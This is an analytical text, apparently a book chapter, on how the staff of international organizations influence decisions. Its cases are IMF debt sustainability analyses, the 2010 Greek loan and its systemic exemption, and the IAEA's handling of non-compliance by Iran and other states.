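Cheng and colleagues extended the work on shareholder influence to 1,013 debt sustainability analyses (DSAs) for 78 low-income countries, covering 2005 to 2024. They compared ratings with economic conditions such as growth, reserves and external debt. If their aid figures are in natural logarithms, as is usual, twice as much US aid went with about 15 per cent lower odds of a worse rating, and twice as much Chinese aid went with about 4 per cent higher odds. They found no consistent link between alignment and errors in growth forecasts.

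These results are preliminary, and the comparison cannot show whether politics caused the difference. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested whether the bias weakened after a 2010 reform that gave China more votes at the IMF and the United States slightly fewer. Some estimates are consistent with a weaker bias, but many are too imprecise to support that conclusion. The test is also hard to interpret because the new voting shares did not take effect until 2016.

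Even a firm correlation with US interests would not show that Washington gave orders. In the model by Malis and colleagues, staff who only want to avoid losing votes favour the dominant state's projects without being asked. Lang and Presbitero found that both political interests and bureaucratic incentives affected overrides, and some of Erce's interviewees blamed career concerns. Staff members' own beliefs may matter too. In *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* (2024), Lang and his co-authors argue that staff bring differing ideological biases to their work, and reject the view that they are "the long arms of powerful states".

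The IMF also has its own interests as a lender. It has reason to be optimistic when a red verdict would interrupt a loan it has already made, as in Argentina. In a restructuring it has reason to be pessimistic, because larger losses for other creditors leave the country better able to repay the IMF. Henning reports that Virketis, of the investment firm HBK Capital Management, found that forecasts for countries in restructuring were too pessimistic by a wide margin. Private investors have an interest in that conclusion. If it is right, loyalty to the large shareholders would not easily explain the pessimism, since those shareholders are often creditors themselves.

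For low-income countries, the evidence of influence by large shareholders is clearer than the evidence that staff pursued their own agenda. In Argentina, the Board, the management and the borrower all wanted the same outcome, which also suited the IMF's interest in its own loan, and the record does not show which of these factors mattered most.

### Rival analyses and the current reforms

Members that distrust a DSA can turn to other analyses, but Henning finds that these remain peripheral to decisions on lending and debt relief. The UN's trade and development body and China's finance ministry have each developed a framework, and Zambia produced its own analysis in 2023 while restructuring its debt. When the G20 countries agreed on a procedure for restructuring low-income countries' debt in 2020, China secured wording that allowed creditors to make a collective assessment alongside the DSA,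 but they have never done so. Creditors need a common figure to negotiate over, and they accept the IMF's because they consider the IMF more objective than any other party.

Timing gives the staff a further advantage. Creditor governments must promise debt relief before the DSA goes to the Board, so they commit without knowing how much relief it will require. The older creditor countries accepted this because they had enough votes to block a loan if they found the amount unacceptable. China has fewer votes and wants to see the DSA earlier. The economists Guzmán and Stiglitz, who criticize the IMF from the borrowers' side, want the DSA published before the Board meets.

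The IMF and the World Bank are revising the low-income framework for the first time since 2017. Their background note, *Review of the Bank-Fund Debt Sustainability Framework for Low Income Countries* (2026), lists better prediction, transparency and policy relevance as the aims. One proposal would change how the framework measures a country's capacity to carry debt, replacing world growth with a measure of that country's own exposure to global conditions. According to its consultation materials, the IMF (2026) expects to put final proposals to both boards in autumn 2026 and start using the new framework in summer 2027.

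Henning's eight proposed reforms focus more on who decides what. He wants staff to have a clear mandate to analyse domestic politics and to state the basis for each judgment in a form that events could prove wrong. For the largest loans, he suggests that one team argue the optimistic case to managers and another the pessimistic case. Above all, he wants to separate the staff's analysis from the Board's decision. If directors want to lend for strategic reasons despite an unfavourable debt sustainability analysis, they should openly make an exception rather than press the staff to change the numbers.

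Under such a rule, a red result like Argentina's could have reached the directors unchanged, though they might still have approved the loan. In *What Policy-Makers Should Watch for* (2026), a brief on the current review, the International Institute for Sustainable Development warns that better DSAs will not solve debt crises while governments and creditors have incentives to delay restructuring.

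## The IMF's 2010 loan to Greece

In 2010 the Executive Board could approve a very large loan only if the borrower's debt was sustainable "with a high probability". The IMF did not yet have the grey zone that later allowed it to lend to Argentina, and its staff were not willing to say that Greece's debt met the required standard. On Sunday 9 May the Board nevertheless lent Greece €30 billion, more than any country had ever borrowed relative to its quota, and changed the rule in the same vote. Directors had received the text of the change only that week, and several did not understand what it meant until one of them raised it at the meeting.

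Most of the evidence about these weeks comes from the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, which works separately from the IMF's management. *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (de Las Casas, 2016), a background paper for that office, reconstructs what directors knew and when. The IMF's procedures do not require minutes of informal Board meetings, so the paper's account of those meetings relies partly on interviews with people who had their own conduct to defend.

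### The rules for very large loans

In 2010 a country could normally borrow up to 600 per cent of its quota in total. The IMF calls anything above its limits exceptional access. The Board had approved several such loans in the 1990s, including one to Korea in 1997 for 1,938 per cent of its quota. In 2002 it decided that a borrower had to meet four criteria:

- It faces exceptional pressure on its balance of payments, the record of money flowing into and out of the country.
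- Its public debt is sustainable in the medium term with a high probability.
- It can expect to borrow from private lenders again while it still owes the IMF money.
- Its reform program has a reasonably strong chance of success, given its politics and institutions.

A country that failed the second criterion could still qualify if it restructured enough debt to pass. Directors also considered whether the danger of a crisis spreading to other countries should count in a borrower's favour. The staff advised against this and the Board agreed (Schadler 2016, *Living with Rules*). Many directors feared that counting this danger would lead to bigger loans for bigger countries.

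In 2003 the Board added a requirement that management (the Managing Director and deputies) consult it informally as soon as they thought such a loan might be appropriate. Without early consultation, directors could first hear of a loan when it was ready for a vote. They could then do little except approve it, because refusing would humiliate the staff and abandon a country in trouble. At least two hours before the meeting, management had to send directors a short note with a diagnosis, an outline of the policies needed, a first judgment on the four criteria and a timetable. Management had to consult the Board again before concluding the talks and before any public statement about the amount. The policy did not explicitly require the first note to include the loan amount.

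### What directors learned, and when

In October 2009 a new Greek government disclosed that the budget deficit for that year would be about 12.5 per cent of GDP, not 3.7 per cent. Investors began to demand much higher interest, and a large repayment was due in May 2010. Euro-area governments at first wanted to handle the crisis without the IMF but changed their minds in late March. From then on, they made decisions faster than the IMF's directors received information.

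| 2010 | Decisions outside the Board | What the Board received |
|---|---|---|
| 25–26 March | Euro-area leaders decide that any rescue will include substantial IMF money | A first informal meeting on Greece |
| 11–12 April | Euro-area governments agree on a three-year program and on €30 billion of their own money for the first year | An informal update |
| 15–16 April | Greece asks for preliminary talks | A short note with no financing figures |
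| 23 April | Greece formally requests a loan | Still no figure, despite repeated questions |
| 2 May | Euro-area finance ministers and the Greek cabinet endorse the program, and the Managing Director announces it | The amount, just before the announcement |
| 5–9 May | Governments have already committed themselves in public | Full documents on 5 and 6 May, and a vote on 9 May |

The Board met informally eight times before the vote, three of them under the early consultation policy. The mid-April note dealt mainly with the risk that the crisis would spread, and concluded that Greece could meet all four criteria if it carried out a strong program. It left out estimates of how much money Greece needed, how much the IMF would lend and how much Europe would contribute, although the staff, the European Commission and the European Central Bank (ECB) already had them. It also left out whether private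 creditors should bear a loss. When directors asked about restructuring at one meeting, staff replied that it had never been on the table and never would be. Many directors later said that they had learned more from the press than from the staff.

The Board met on 2 May, just before officials announced the program in Brussels. At the meeting, directors heard that the IMF would lend €30 billion, or 3,212 per cent of Greece's quota, alongside €80 billion from euro-area governments. They had no time to consult their own governments before the figures became public. They had two days to study the full documents instead of the usual two weeks.

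De Las Casas gives several reasons for this. Events moved fast, coordination with the European institutions was difficult, and management gained room to act by keeping the Board at a distance. Directors may not have pushed back hard enough. Management also feared leaks, and the Board had leaked before. That fear was reasonable, because investors who heard that IMF staff doubted Greece's debt would have had another reason to sell. But euro-area finance ministers, who could also leak, seem to have received better information from the Commission and the ECB than the Board received from its own staff.

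### How the rule changed

The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office found senior staff almost evenly split over whether Greece could repay. Some thought Greece could manage without restructuring its debt if it took strong action. Others thought the debt could not be judged sustainable with high probability and that a well-run restructuring was feasible. Still others shared these doubts about the debt but thought there was too little time to restructure it, or that doing so was too risky while Europe had no fund to protect other countries.

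IMF staff compromised by judging the debt sustainable, but not with a high probability. Schadler questions whether many of them believed this, since most of the people interviewed thought the debt was either clearly sustainable or clearly not. Calling the debt unsustainable would have blocked the loan unless Greece restructured, while calling it sustainable with a high probability would have required the doubters to endorse something they thought was false. The compromise let them put their doubts on record and still support the loan.

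It also meant that Greece failed the second criterion. The IMF's chief lawyer advised that the Board had no power to make an exception for a single country, so management decided to change the criterion for everyone. A country could now get a very large loan without its debt being sustainable with a high probability, if there was a high risk of its crisis spreading internationally. This change, which became known as the systemic exemption, reversed the Board's 2002 decision.

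*Greece* (2010), the IMF staff report on the loan request, amends the IMF's lending policy in three sentences of its assessment of the second criterion. In the first, staff call the debt sustainable but decline to say this is highly probable because so much is uncertain. The second justifies the loan by the risk to other countries, and the third adds that the approach "would also be available in similar cases". A director reading quickly could easily miss the policy change.

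According to internal documents cited by de Las Casas, participants in a meeting of management and staff worried that changing the policy might damage the program's credibility with investors. Staff noted that they could make the change quietly by embedding it in the report. On 9 May, they said they had been considering the change for "a couple of weeks", during which they had not told the Board. One senior official considered the criteria "bureaucratic rules" that should not get in the way of fighting a global fire.

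After a director pointed out the sentences on 9 May, several others objected that the change was "hidden". Some wanted an exception for Greece alone, and some wanted a separate meeting or at least a full paragraph on the change. The chief lawyer repeated that the Board could not make an exception for one country. Directors could not vote on the rule separately, because approving the loan also approved the new rule. Nobody voted against or abstained, though one director later said he had felt "cornered". The IMF's press release did not mention the change.

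Directors had some means of resisting. A majority of the Board can postpone an item, and any director can ask to put one on the agenda. Several directors suggested returning to the new exemption soon, but the Board did not discuss it until a seminar in mid-2013. By then, the Board had relied on the exemption again for Ireland in December 2010 and Portugal in May 2011.

### A forecast that directors could not rework

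IMF staff expected Greek debt to peak at 149 per cent of GDP in 2013 and fall to 120 per cent by 2020. This forecast depended on how much the economy would shrink while the government cut its deficit. The fiscal multiplier is the output lost for each unit of budget tightening. The program was meant to improve the primary balance by about 9.5 per cent of GDP over three years. That tightening alone would reduce output by a little under 5 per cent if the multiplier were 0.5, and by about 9.5 per cent if it were 1.

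IMF staff said in later interviews that they had used a fiscal multiplier of 0.5, but the report to the Board did not give the number. In October 2010, IMF researchers published estimates suggesting that the multiplier is at least twice as high when a country cannot cut interest rates or let its currency fall. Greece could do neither because it was a member of the euro.

The staff forecast that output would fall by 5.5 per cent between 2009 and 2012, but it fell by almost 18 per cent. Schadler finds that falling output was by far the largest reason the debt forecast failed. Debt reached 177 per cent of GDP in 2014, even though private creditors had taken losses in a restructuring two years earlier. The staff did not substantially revise the growth forecast until December 2011, after the IMF and its European partners had decided on that restructuring.

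Several directors strongly questioned the growth forecast at the meeting on 9 May. Without the multiplier and the other assumptions behind it, however, they could not show where it went wrong or how much higher the debt might go. A large treasury could have prepared its own forecast beforehand, but a small government had only two days to do so.

### Who decided the loan

The staff and management controlled what the Board learned, when it learned it and in what words. De Las Casas concludes that they followed the letter of the early consultation policy but not its purpose. For example, they consulted the Board before announcing the amount, but too late for directors to respond. The Board could no longer guide the negotiations or hold management to account for them, and some directors described its role as a "theatrical exercise". The secretariat thus had considerable autonomy, but it is much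 less clear that it also had influence over the loan.

Governments had settled the main question, whether to restructure Greece's debt, before the IMF joined the talks. The Commission, the ECB and some euro-area governments firmly opposed restructuring, and Greece accepted their position as a condition of receiving European aid. A former senior staff member told the evaluators that by then "the train had already left the station". The staff's own preference was clearer in Ireland later that year, when they pushed for senior creditors of Irish banks to take losses. The IMF and the European institutions ruled this out after a teleconference between the G7 finance ministers and the heads of the ECB and the IMF, and the IMF still lent to Ireland.

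Some members were also much better informed than others. Euro-area countries held over 30 per cent of the votes and took part in the European institutions that negotiated alongside the IMF. Their directors could ask their capitals for details, while most other directors had no direct source. The gap may have been smaller in practice, because the Managing Director often dealt with European finance ministers in person, and one interviewee thought that this left the European directors short of information too.

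Members with their own sources of information voted the same way as members without them, which suggests that the missing information did not decide the vote. A loan needs a majority, so euro-area countries could not have approved it alone, but the Independent Evaluation Office reports that members with most of the voting power preferred not to restructure Greece's debt at the outset.

Directors told the evaluators that fuller and earlier information would have had little or no impact on the final decisions. Although statements made years later can be self-serving, this admission is fairly credible because directors would have had a better excuse for approving a loan that went badly if they had claimed that the staff misled them. Many also said that they had personally doubted the program but supported it on instructions from their governments.

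The secretariat probably did have influence over the systemic exemption. The Independent Evaluation Office describes the exemption as a purely internal decision that the IMF's European partners had not requested. Schadler found no evidence that any government official played a direct role, and many of the officials interviewed were not fully aware that the criteria existed. Directors suggested alternatives as soon as they understood the change, and with two weeks' notice they might have insisted on an expiry date or an early review. Instead, the exemption stayed in force for more than five years.

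Management found other ways to act without the Board. In 2012 euro-area governments invited the IMF to monitor their rescue of Spain's banks. Management classed the work as technical assistance, which it can approve by itself, although it could have treated it as surveillance and involved the Board formally.

In Greece, however, the staff used their control over procedure to enable a loan that powerful members already wanted. The loan also suited the IMF, and many of its staff were excited that Europe had invited them to take part. The case is good evidence that a secretariat can change its organization's rules while members are not paying attention, but it does little to show that the staff led governments into a loan they would otherwise have refused.

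### The IMF's own verdict

The IMF's rules require an evaluation after every loan of this kind. *Greece* (2013), written by IMF staff, concluded that Greece had not met the original debt criterion. With hindsight, it also found it debatable whether Greece had met the criteria on market access and the program's chances of success. It called the program a "holding operation" that gave the euro area time to build a rescue fund but also gave private creditors time to get their money out and leave taxpayers with the risk. The evaluation thought that an immediate restructuring would have been better for Greece but that the euro-area governments would not have accepted it. It still considered the loan justified, because a Greek default might have set off another panic less than two years after the collapse of the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

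Three of the team's seven members came from the European Department, which had prepared the loan. The team was still frank about the forecasts, but it said little about the procedure except that changing the policy in this way was unusual and entirely legal. Three years later, the Independent Evaluation Office gave a fuller account of how little the Board had known.

The team's argument about contagion was also weaker than their confidence suggests. Schadler found that staff had studied the effects of a severe default and of a Greek exit from the euro, but apparently not those of an orderly restructuring. Nor had they examined whether postponing a restructuring might itself unsettle markets. A director asked about this on 9 May and got no answer. Two days earlier, the legal experts Buchheit and Gulati had published a restructuring plan that they thought would take five to six months. In Pei's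 model, an expert's bias can show in what she chooses not to study. Urgency could explain the gap in the staff's work just as well. In either case, directors could not have learned the answer from the staff's files, because the staff had not done the analysis.

In January 2016 the Board replaced the exemption with the grey-zone rules. The staff now argued that delaying action on debt can hurt the borrower's prospects and put the IMF's money at risk. They also argued that official loans leave the remaining private creditors worse off in a later restructuring, and that the prospect of rescue encourages careless lending. Delay might not even contain contagion, they said, because it leaves investors' doubts about the debt unresolved. Some staff had already warned in 2010 that investors would use the delay to pull out.

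### How management consults the Board now

In 2024, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office revisited the subject and found that the problem extended beyond Greece. It reported that in nearly half of all cases, directors received the first note a day or less before the meeting. Management rarely consulted them before concluding talks with the borrower, and it held the expected additional consultations only in high-profile cases.

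According to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), directors thought the IMF had sought a generally good balance between rules and flexibility. Hagan (2025), a former General Counsel of the IMF, was harsher, declaring in the subtitle of *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* that the policy is not working.

Management responded in October 2025. Under the *Management Implementation Plan for the IEO Evaluation* (Sbrancia, Ari and Yackovlev, 2025), staff will generally send directors the first note a week ahead and never less than two days ahead. The old minimum was two hours. Management will also issue guidance on early and regular consultation, but it keeps discretion over the format, timing and content. The plan scheduled the guidance on notes for early 2026 and a review of the whole policy for 2027.

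These changes would have helped the Board only a little in 2010. Directors received the April note the day before they discussed it, so the two-day minimum would have given them one more day. They might still not have learned the amount, since staff may be unable to disclose it while talks continue, as Sbrancia and colleagues warn. An earlier note would not have revealed the systemic exemption either, because the staff devised it later.

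The 2027 review will consider letting the Board, in rare cases, approve a loan that fails the criteria, for stated strategic or political reasons. This resembles Henning's proposal for open exceptions. Many directors have reservations, partly because the clause could stigmatize the countries that use it. In 2010, such a clause would have let management openly ask the Board to override the debt criterion for Greece without changing it for every other member.

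## The IAEA and Iran, 2002 to 2011: from inspection to finding

Unlike IMF staff, who had to predict whether Greece would repay, inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency deal mostly with what has already happened, and dust samples from a workshop can show that a government's account is false. Even so, the agency's Board of Governors did not find Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement until 24 September 2005, and it based that finding on a report from November 2003. During those 22 months, governments and staff argued more about how to classify Iran's actions than about what Iran had done.

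The agency checks nuclear material through accounting, inspections and analysis, together known as safeguards. States that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any and to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. Each signs an agreement with the agency, declares its material and facilities, and lets inspectors in.

### Who must report what

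Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, sets out how the agency handles non-compliance. Inspectors determine whether a state is complying and must report any non-compliance to the Director General, who must pass the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy any non-compliance that it finds, and reports it to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance, but only the Security Council can impose sanctions.

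Read literally, the article gives nobody a choice about whether to report. But according to Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting*, its drafters had in mind projects for which the agency itself would supply material. The later agreements under the NPT are looser. The Director General reports "relevant information", and the Board "may" go to the Security Council if the agency cannot verify that no material has gone into weapons. Goldschmidt (2009), who headed the safeguards department during most of the dispute over Iran, adds in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that the last steps can come one after another or all at once.

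Member states have also never agreed on what non-compliance is. The agency's 2022 glossary defines it as a violation of a state's safeguards obligations, but the glossary has no legal status, and its definition would cover a late inventory report. Alvira (2026), in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, suggests that members left the term open so they could handle unusual cases. In practice the staff settle most irregularities with the state without taking them to the Board. This gives the staff a good deal of discretion, because the Board cannot debate cases it does not know about.

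### From declaration to report

Inspectors compare a state's declaration with a plant's records and with their own measurements and samples. In Vienna, analysts add satellite images, scientific publications and intelligence from member states. A team for each country weighs all this and drafts a conclusion. The head of the safeguards department decides whether a problem is credible enough to take to the Director General, who decides whether to raise it with the Board. Before the Board meets, safeguards experts brief the delegates and answer technical questions.

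Some of these judgments are close. In North Korea, the first gap inspectors found between declared and actual material was 60 grams, below the 100 grams the staff normally treated as a discrepancy. The staff argued about it at length before telling the Director General, who took the case to the Board. It was the only major case the agency detected by itself.

Several governments had briefed the IAEA on possible secret nuclear work in Iran since the early 1990s, but their claims were too vague to act on. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group publicly named two undeclared sites, Natanz and Arak. The United States had reportedly briefed the agency already. When Director General Mohamed ElBaradei visited in February 2003, Iran acknowledged that it was building plants at Natanz to enrich uranium. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges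 can produce the low share needed for power reactors and the high share needed for bombs.

Iran at first denied testing centrifuge parts with nuclear material. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), ElBaradei's report of 10 November, describes the findings and admissions that contradicted this account. In August 2003 inspectors took samples at a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company in Tehran and found particles of high and low enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared inventory. In October Iran admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with 1.9 kilograms of uranium gas, which it had earlier said was lost through leaking valves. Inspectors also found a uranium compound in waste that should not have contained it, and Iran then admitted making the compound from material it had reported as lost in processing.

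Iran blamed the highly enriched uranium particles in the samples on contaminated parts from abroad. The samples could not show who had enriched the uranium, so the IAEA's staff also had to investigate the suppliers. But no government could have taken these samples itself, so the staff had data that even the United States lacked, although they needed someone else's tip to know where to look.

### A report without the word

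The IAEA's November 2003 report described undeclared conversion experiments between 1981 and 1993, enrichment tests with centrifuges and lasers, and the separation of a small amount of plutonium. In the excerpt that accompanies the Arms Control Association's *Iran Slapped for Clandestine Nuclear Activities*, ElBaradei accuses Iran of a "policy of concealment" and of "breaches of its obligation to comply". He did not use the term "non-compliance". He also wrote that there was so far "no evidence" linking the work to a weapons program, but that it would take time to conclude that Iran's nuclear program was entirely peaceful.

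The United States had wanted the Board to find Iran in non-compliance since June and was furious. Its ambassador told the Board that the agency was dismissing facts its own investigation had uncovered. One of the experts Findlay consulted thought ElBaradei had used "evidence" to mean "proof". Findlay considers ElBaradei's sentence technically true but unnecessary.

ElBaradei deliberately avoided the term "non-compliance". His lawyers had advised him that it meant the same thing as "breach", and that he could decide whether and when to report a case and what to call it. The difference was political, because Article XII.C used "non-compliance" and Washington argued that using the term would oblige the Board to go to the Security Council. ElBaradei said he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. He also feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done, and his sympathizers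 say he wanted more time for diplomacy. Some member states had also pressed the staff to leave the term out, according to Olli Heinonen, a senior inspector on the case.

France, Germany and Britain were negotiating with Iran and had indicated that the matter could stay with the IAEA in Vienna if Iran cooperated. That November the Board adopted ElBaradei's terms, deploring Iran's "failures and breaches" and leaving out "non-compliance". His 2004 reports also left out "non-compliance". In the first half of 2005 he sent the Board no written report on Iran, and his deputy briefed delegates orally. The three European governments, whose new agreement with Iran needed time, supported this.

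The reports that did arrive were hard to use. By 2004 they had become so long and technical that the staff began leaving out the background. Findlay notes that small delegations without technical support then had to reconstruct it from earlier reports. But the Board published the Iran reports from the start, at the suggestion of the United States, so outside experts could help with them.

### The votes of 2005 and 2006

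In August 2005, under a new president, Iran resumed converting uranium, and its agreement with the Europeans collapsed. The European governments then proposed a finding of non-compliance. ElBaradei's new report listed progress as well as failures and contained no dramatic discovery. The IAEA's resolution, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2005), instead bases its finding on the failures "as detailed in" the report of November 2003. Russia and China opposed reporting Iran to the Security Council, and the resolution postpones that step.

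| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Finding of non-compliance | 22 | 1 (Venezuela) | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Report to the Security Council | 27 | 3 (Cuba, Syria, Venezuela) | 5 |

The September figures come from the IAEA's tally (2005) and the February figures from Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006). After the first vote, ElBaradei was asked whether he had ever reported non-compliance. He replied that he had reported a breach and that it was up to the Board to judge whether this was non-compliance (*Press Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei on Iran*). By February Iran had begun removing the agency's seals from enrichment equipment. Russia and China had abstained in September but voted in favour in February (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*). The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in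 December 2006.

In September, the United States, Britain and France voted in favour, while Russia and China abstained. All five had their own intelligence services, so a lack of independent information does not explain their disagreement. India's vote in favour was a surprise and seems to have been unrelated to the nuclear evidence. Observers quoted in Nuclear Engineering International's *Iran feels the heat* attributed it to India's new relationship with the United States.

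It is harder to say whether ElBaradei's wording delayed the finding. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's representative on the Board, thought that more members would have voted for the finding if ElBaradei had not argued privately against it. Findlay doubts this, since Iran's own lobbying and solidarity among the non-aligned states probably mattered more. The case of Libya supports Findlay, because ElBaradei's choice of word did not stop the Board there when its members agreed. In December 2003 Libya revealed a secret enrichment project and weapon designs. ElBaradei again wrote "breach" in his report, and the Board responded by finding non-compliance, though it told the Security Council for information only.

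The United States wanted Iran referred to the Security Council in June 2003, but the referral came more than two and a half years later. The delay was due more to the European governments, which wanted time for their talks and changed their position when the talks failed, than to ElBaradei's wording. His wording made waiting easier to defend and may have added some months. It also shows that the agency's most powerful member could not dictate the language of a report.

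### South Korea and Egypt

While Iran's case was before the Board, two other countries turned out to have hidden nuclear work. South Korea disclosed in August 2004 that scientists at a state institute had enriched about 200 milligrams of uranium with lasers in 2000. Inspectors also learned of undeclared uranium conversion and a plutonium experiment dating from the 1980s. IAEA staff themselves discovered undeclared work in Egypt, some of it up to 40 years old, when they noticed scientific publications about it.

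ElBaradei reported "failures" by South Korea and Egypt. He called South Korea's a matter of "serious concern" and Egypt's a matter of "concern", but did not use "breach" or "non-compliance" for either. The Board passed no resolution. Its chair summed up the discussion in ElBaradei's terms, and neither case went to the Security Council. This is why the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2022) counts only six cases of non-compliance, although Findlay lists eight cases that led to special reports.

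The reasons for leniency were that the quantities were small, both governments cooperated, and South Korea said its scientists had acted without permission. But Article XII.C sets no minimum quantity, and some of Iran's experiments were small too. Iran had processed about 3 kilograms of irradiated uranium to extract plutonium, while South Korea had irradiated 2.5 kilograms. South Korea had also refused the agency's requests to visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Goldschmidt thought South Korea was clearly in non-compliance and that politics was at least part of the reason for sparing it.

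Iran's record was still worse, because it repeatedly changed its story and was building a commercial-scale enrichment plant. South Korea was also a close ally of the United States, whose ambassador told the Board that the violation was not worth reporting. ElBaradei was Egyptian, but Heinonen recalled that ElBaradei was keen to pursue Egypt, partly because he was standing for re-election. The staff's mild terms for South Korea and Egypt suited the members that might have objected, so the outcome cannot show who influenced whom.

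ElBaradei edited his inspectors' drafts more than his predecessor, Hans Blix, had. Tariq Rauf, one of his former officials, says ElBaradei never substantially altered a report, though he questioned the department's recommendations and sometimes suggested waiting until a case was clearer. Heinonen objects that waiting gave the guilty party time to fix the problem before further inspections. Delegates who saw only the final text could not tell which judgments came from inspectors and which from the Director General's office.

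### Why governments share secrets with inspectors

The agency has no spies, so it depends on governments for much of what it knows about hidden sites. In *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019), Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson argue that a government that discovers a rival's secret plant may want others to act, but that publishing the evidence could expose the agent or satellite that found it. If the government instead gives the evidence to an organization that can keep a secret, the staff can check it and announce a conclusion without revealing the source. Carnegie and Carson find that governments shared more intelligence with the IAEA after it began protecting that material better, and that the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. They also warn that the arrangement gives well-informed states a subtle form of influence.

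Part of member states' influence over the agency comes from choosing what information to share. American and British specialists had visited more than ten sites in Libya before the agency heard of the country's nuclear program in December 2003. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, but the United States did not give the agency its information until April 2008. ElBaradei complained that the delay had made the agency look foolish. In both cases, the usual information asymmetry was reversed, because a few members knew more than the secretariat and decided when to tell it.

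Staff can still reject information that states give them. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States claimed that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons program, citing high-strength aluminium tubes that it said were for centrifuges and documents about uranium purchases from Niger. The agency's inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and could examine the tubes and question the engineers. They also compared the Niger documents with genuine correspondence and found that the form, contents and signatures did not match.

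On 7 March 2003 ElBaradei told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic, that the tubes were probably for rockets, and that inspectors had found no sign of a revived program. According to Findlay, ElBaradei had taken advice on "less sensational terminology" for the forgeries. Two weeks later the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. American investigators then searched the country and found that the program had not been revived.

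The agency's staff had contradicted their most powerful member on a question of war, and they were right, but their report did not change Washington's decision. It may have strengthened the governments that refused to authorize the invasion, though France, Germany and Russia had opposed the invasion before ElBaradei spoke. The episode is strong evidence that the staff could act autonomously, but only weak evidence that they influenced what states did.

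### The annex of November 2011

The staff had far less access to Iran's alleged work on weapons and relied more on intelligence. A large set of files, said to come from a laptop, described high-explosive tests and the redesign of a missile warhead. From 2008 the Director General's reports included a section on "possible military dimensions". In November 2011 Yukiya Amano, who had succeeded ElBaradei, set out the whole case in a 14-page annex. It covered detonators, bomb components, computer modelling, preparations for a nuclear test and fitting a device to a missile. The staff concluded that Iran had run a structured program before the end of 2003 and that some activities might have continued afterwards.

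According to the annex, the core of the material was more than a thousand pages of documents from one member state, and more than ten others had supplied information on matters such as purchases, finances and travel. The staff questioned the first state about its forensic tests and sources. They added satellite images, open publications, their own inspection results and interviews, including one with a leading member of the illicit network that had sold centrifuge technology to Iran. They then checked whether the accounts agreed on the technical details, the people and organizations involved, and the dates. They judged the information "overall, credible", a phrase that Findlay had not seen in earlier IAEA reports and that reminded him of American intelligence assessments.

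Agreement between sources is good evidence only if the sources are independent. If several governments had passed on reports from the same intelligence service, their agreement would prove little, and a reader of the annex could not rule this out. Iran dismissed the documents as forgeries. The agency had complained that some governments that supplied information would not let it show Iran the originals, which made Iran's denials harder to test. Governments are more willing to share intelligence when it is kept confidential, but this also prevents others from checking it.

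Robert Kelley, a nuclear engineer and former director at the agency, objected in 2012 that nearly all the items were undated or older than 2004, so they gave little evidence of what Iran was doing by then. Others questioned Amano's independence. In a leaked 2009 cable, American diplomats reported that he had assured them he sided with the United States on key strategic decisions, including the handling of Iran. The cable is a reason for suspicion but does not show that he changed any technical judgment. Agency staff had also been troubled by the files under ElBaradei, who was not accused of working for Washington.

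The staff could verify much less in Iran in 2011 than they had in Iraq, where they examined the tubes themselves and identified a forged letter by comparing it with real ones. In Iran they had to judge mostly from documents whether experiments had taken place years before. Their conclusion about the period before 2003 rested on several kinds of evidence and was reasonably strong, but the suggestion that work had continued after that was much weaker.

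The annex contained little that was new to the governments that had supplied the intelligence. It was valuable to them because a secretariat known for contradicting Washington now endorsed much of what they had claimed. Members without intelligence services had to decide how far to trust that endorsement. On 18 November 2011 the Board voted 32 to 2, with one abstention, to express "deep and increasing concern". Russia voted in favour although it had criticized the report as politicized. The resolution made no new finding of non-compliance against Iran, and the Board did not make one until June 2025.

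## The IAEA and Iran, 2018 to 2026: from the finding to the loss of access

In July 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment in return for sanctions relief. That December Amano gave the Board a final assessment of Iran's alleged past weapons work, and the Board closed its consideration of the subject. The dispute seemed to be over, and Amano's staff turned to monitoring the new deal, which gave them extra cameras and access. Then, in early 2018, Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, write that the agency now holds the whole archive.

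The United States left the deal in May 2018. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), official reports showed that Iran complied until July 2019, when it began to exceed the deal's limits.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2018 and 2019 the staff reviewed all the information they had about Iran and were left with questions about four places that Iran had never declared. The table compares their later conclusions, as Albright and colleagues summarize them, with Iran's answers in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), from its Permanent Mission to the IAEA.

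| Site | What the staff think Iran did there | What inspectors found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Stored nuclear material or equipment from other sites until 2018 | Man-made uranium particles, 2019 | Warehouses and a scrap yard, contaminated by saboteurs |
| Varamin | Ran a pilot plant for converting uranium until 2003 | Man-made uranium particles, 2020 | A sodium sulphate works, contaminated by saboteurs |
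| Marivan | Tested explosives for a bomb in 2003 | Man-made uranium particles, 2020 | A disused mine where workers destroyed old munitions |
| Lavisan-Shian | Made parts for a bomb from uranium metal in 2003 | Nothing, because Iran had cleared the ground before they came in 2004 | A city road project |

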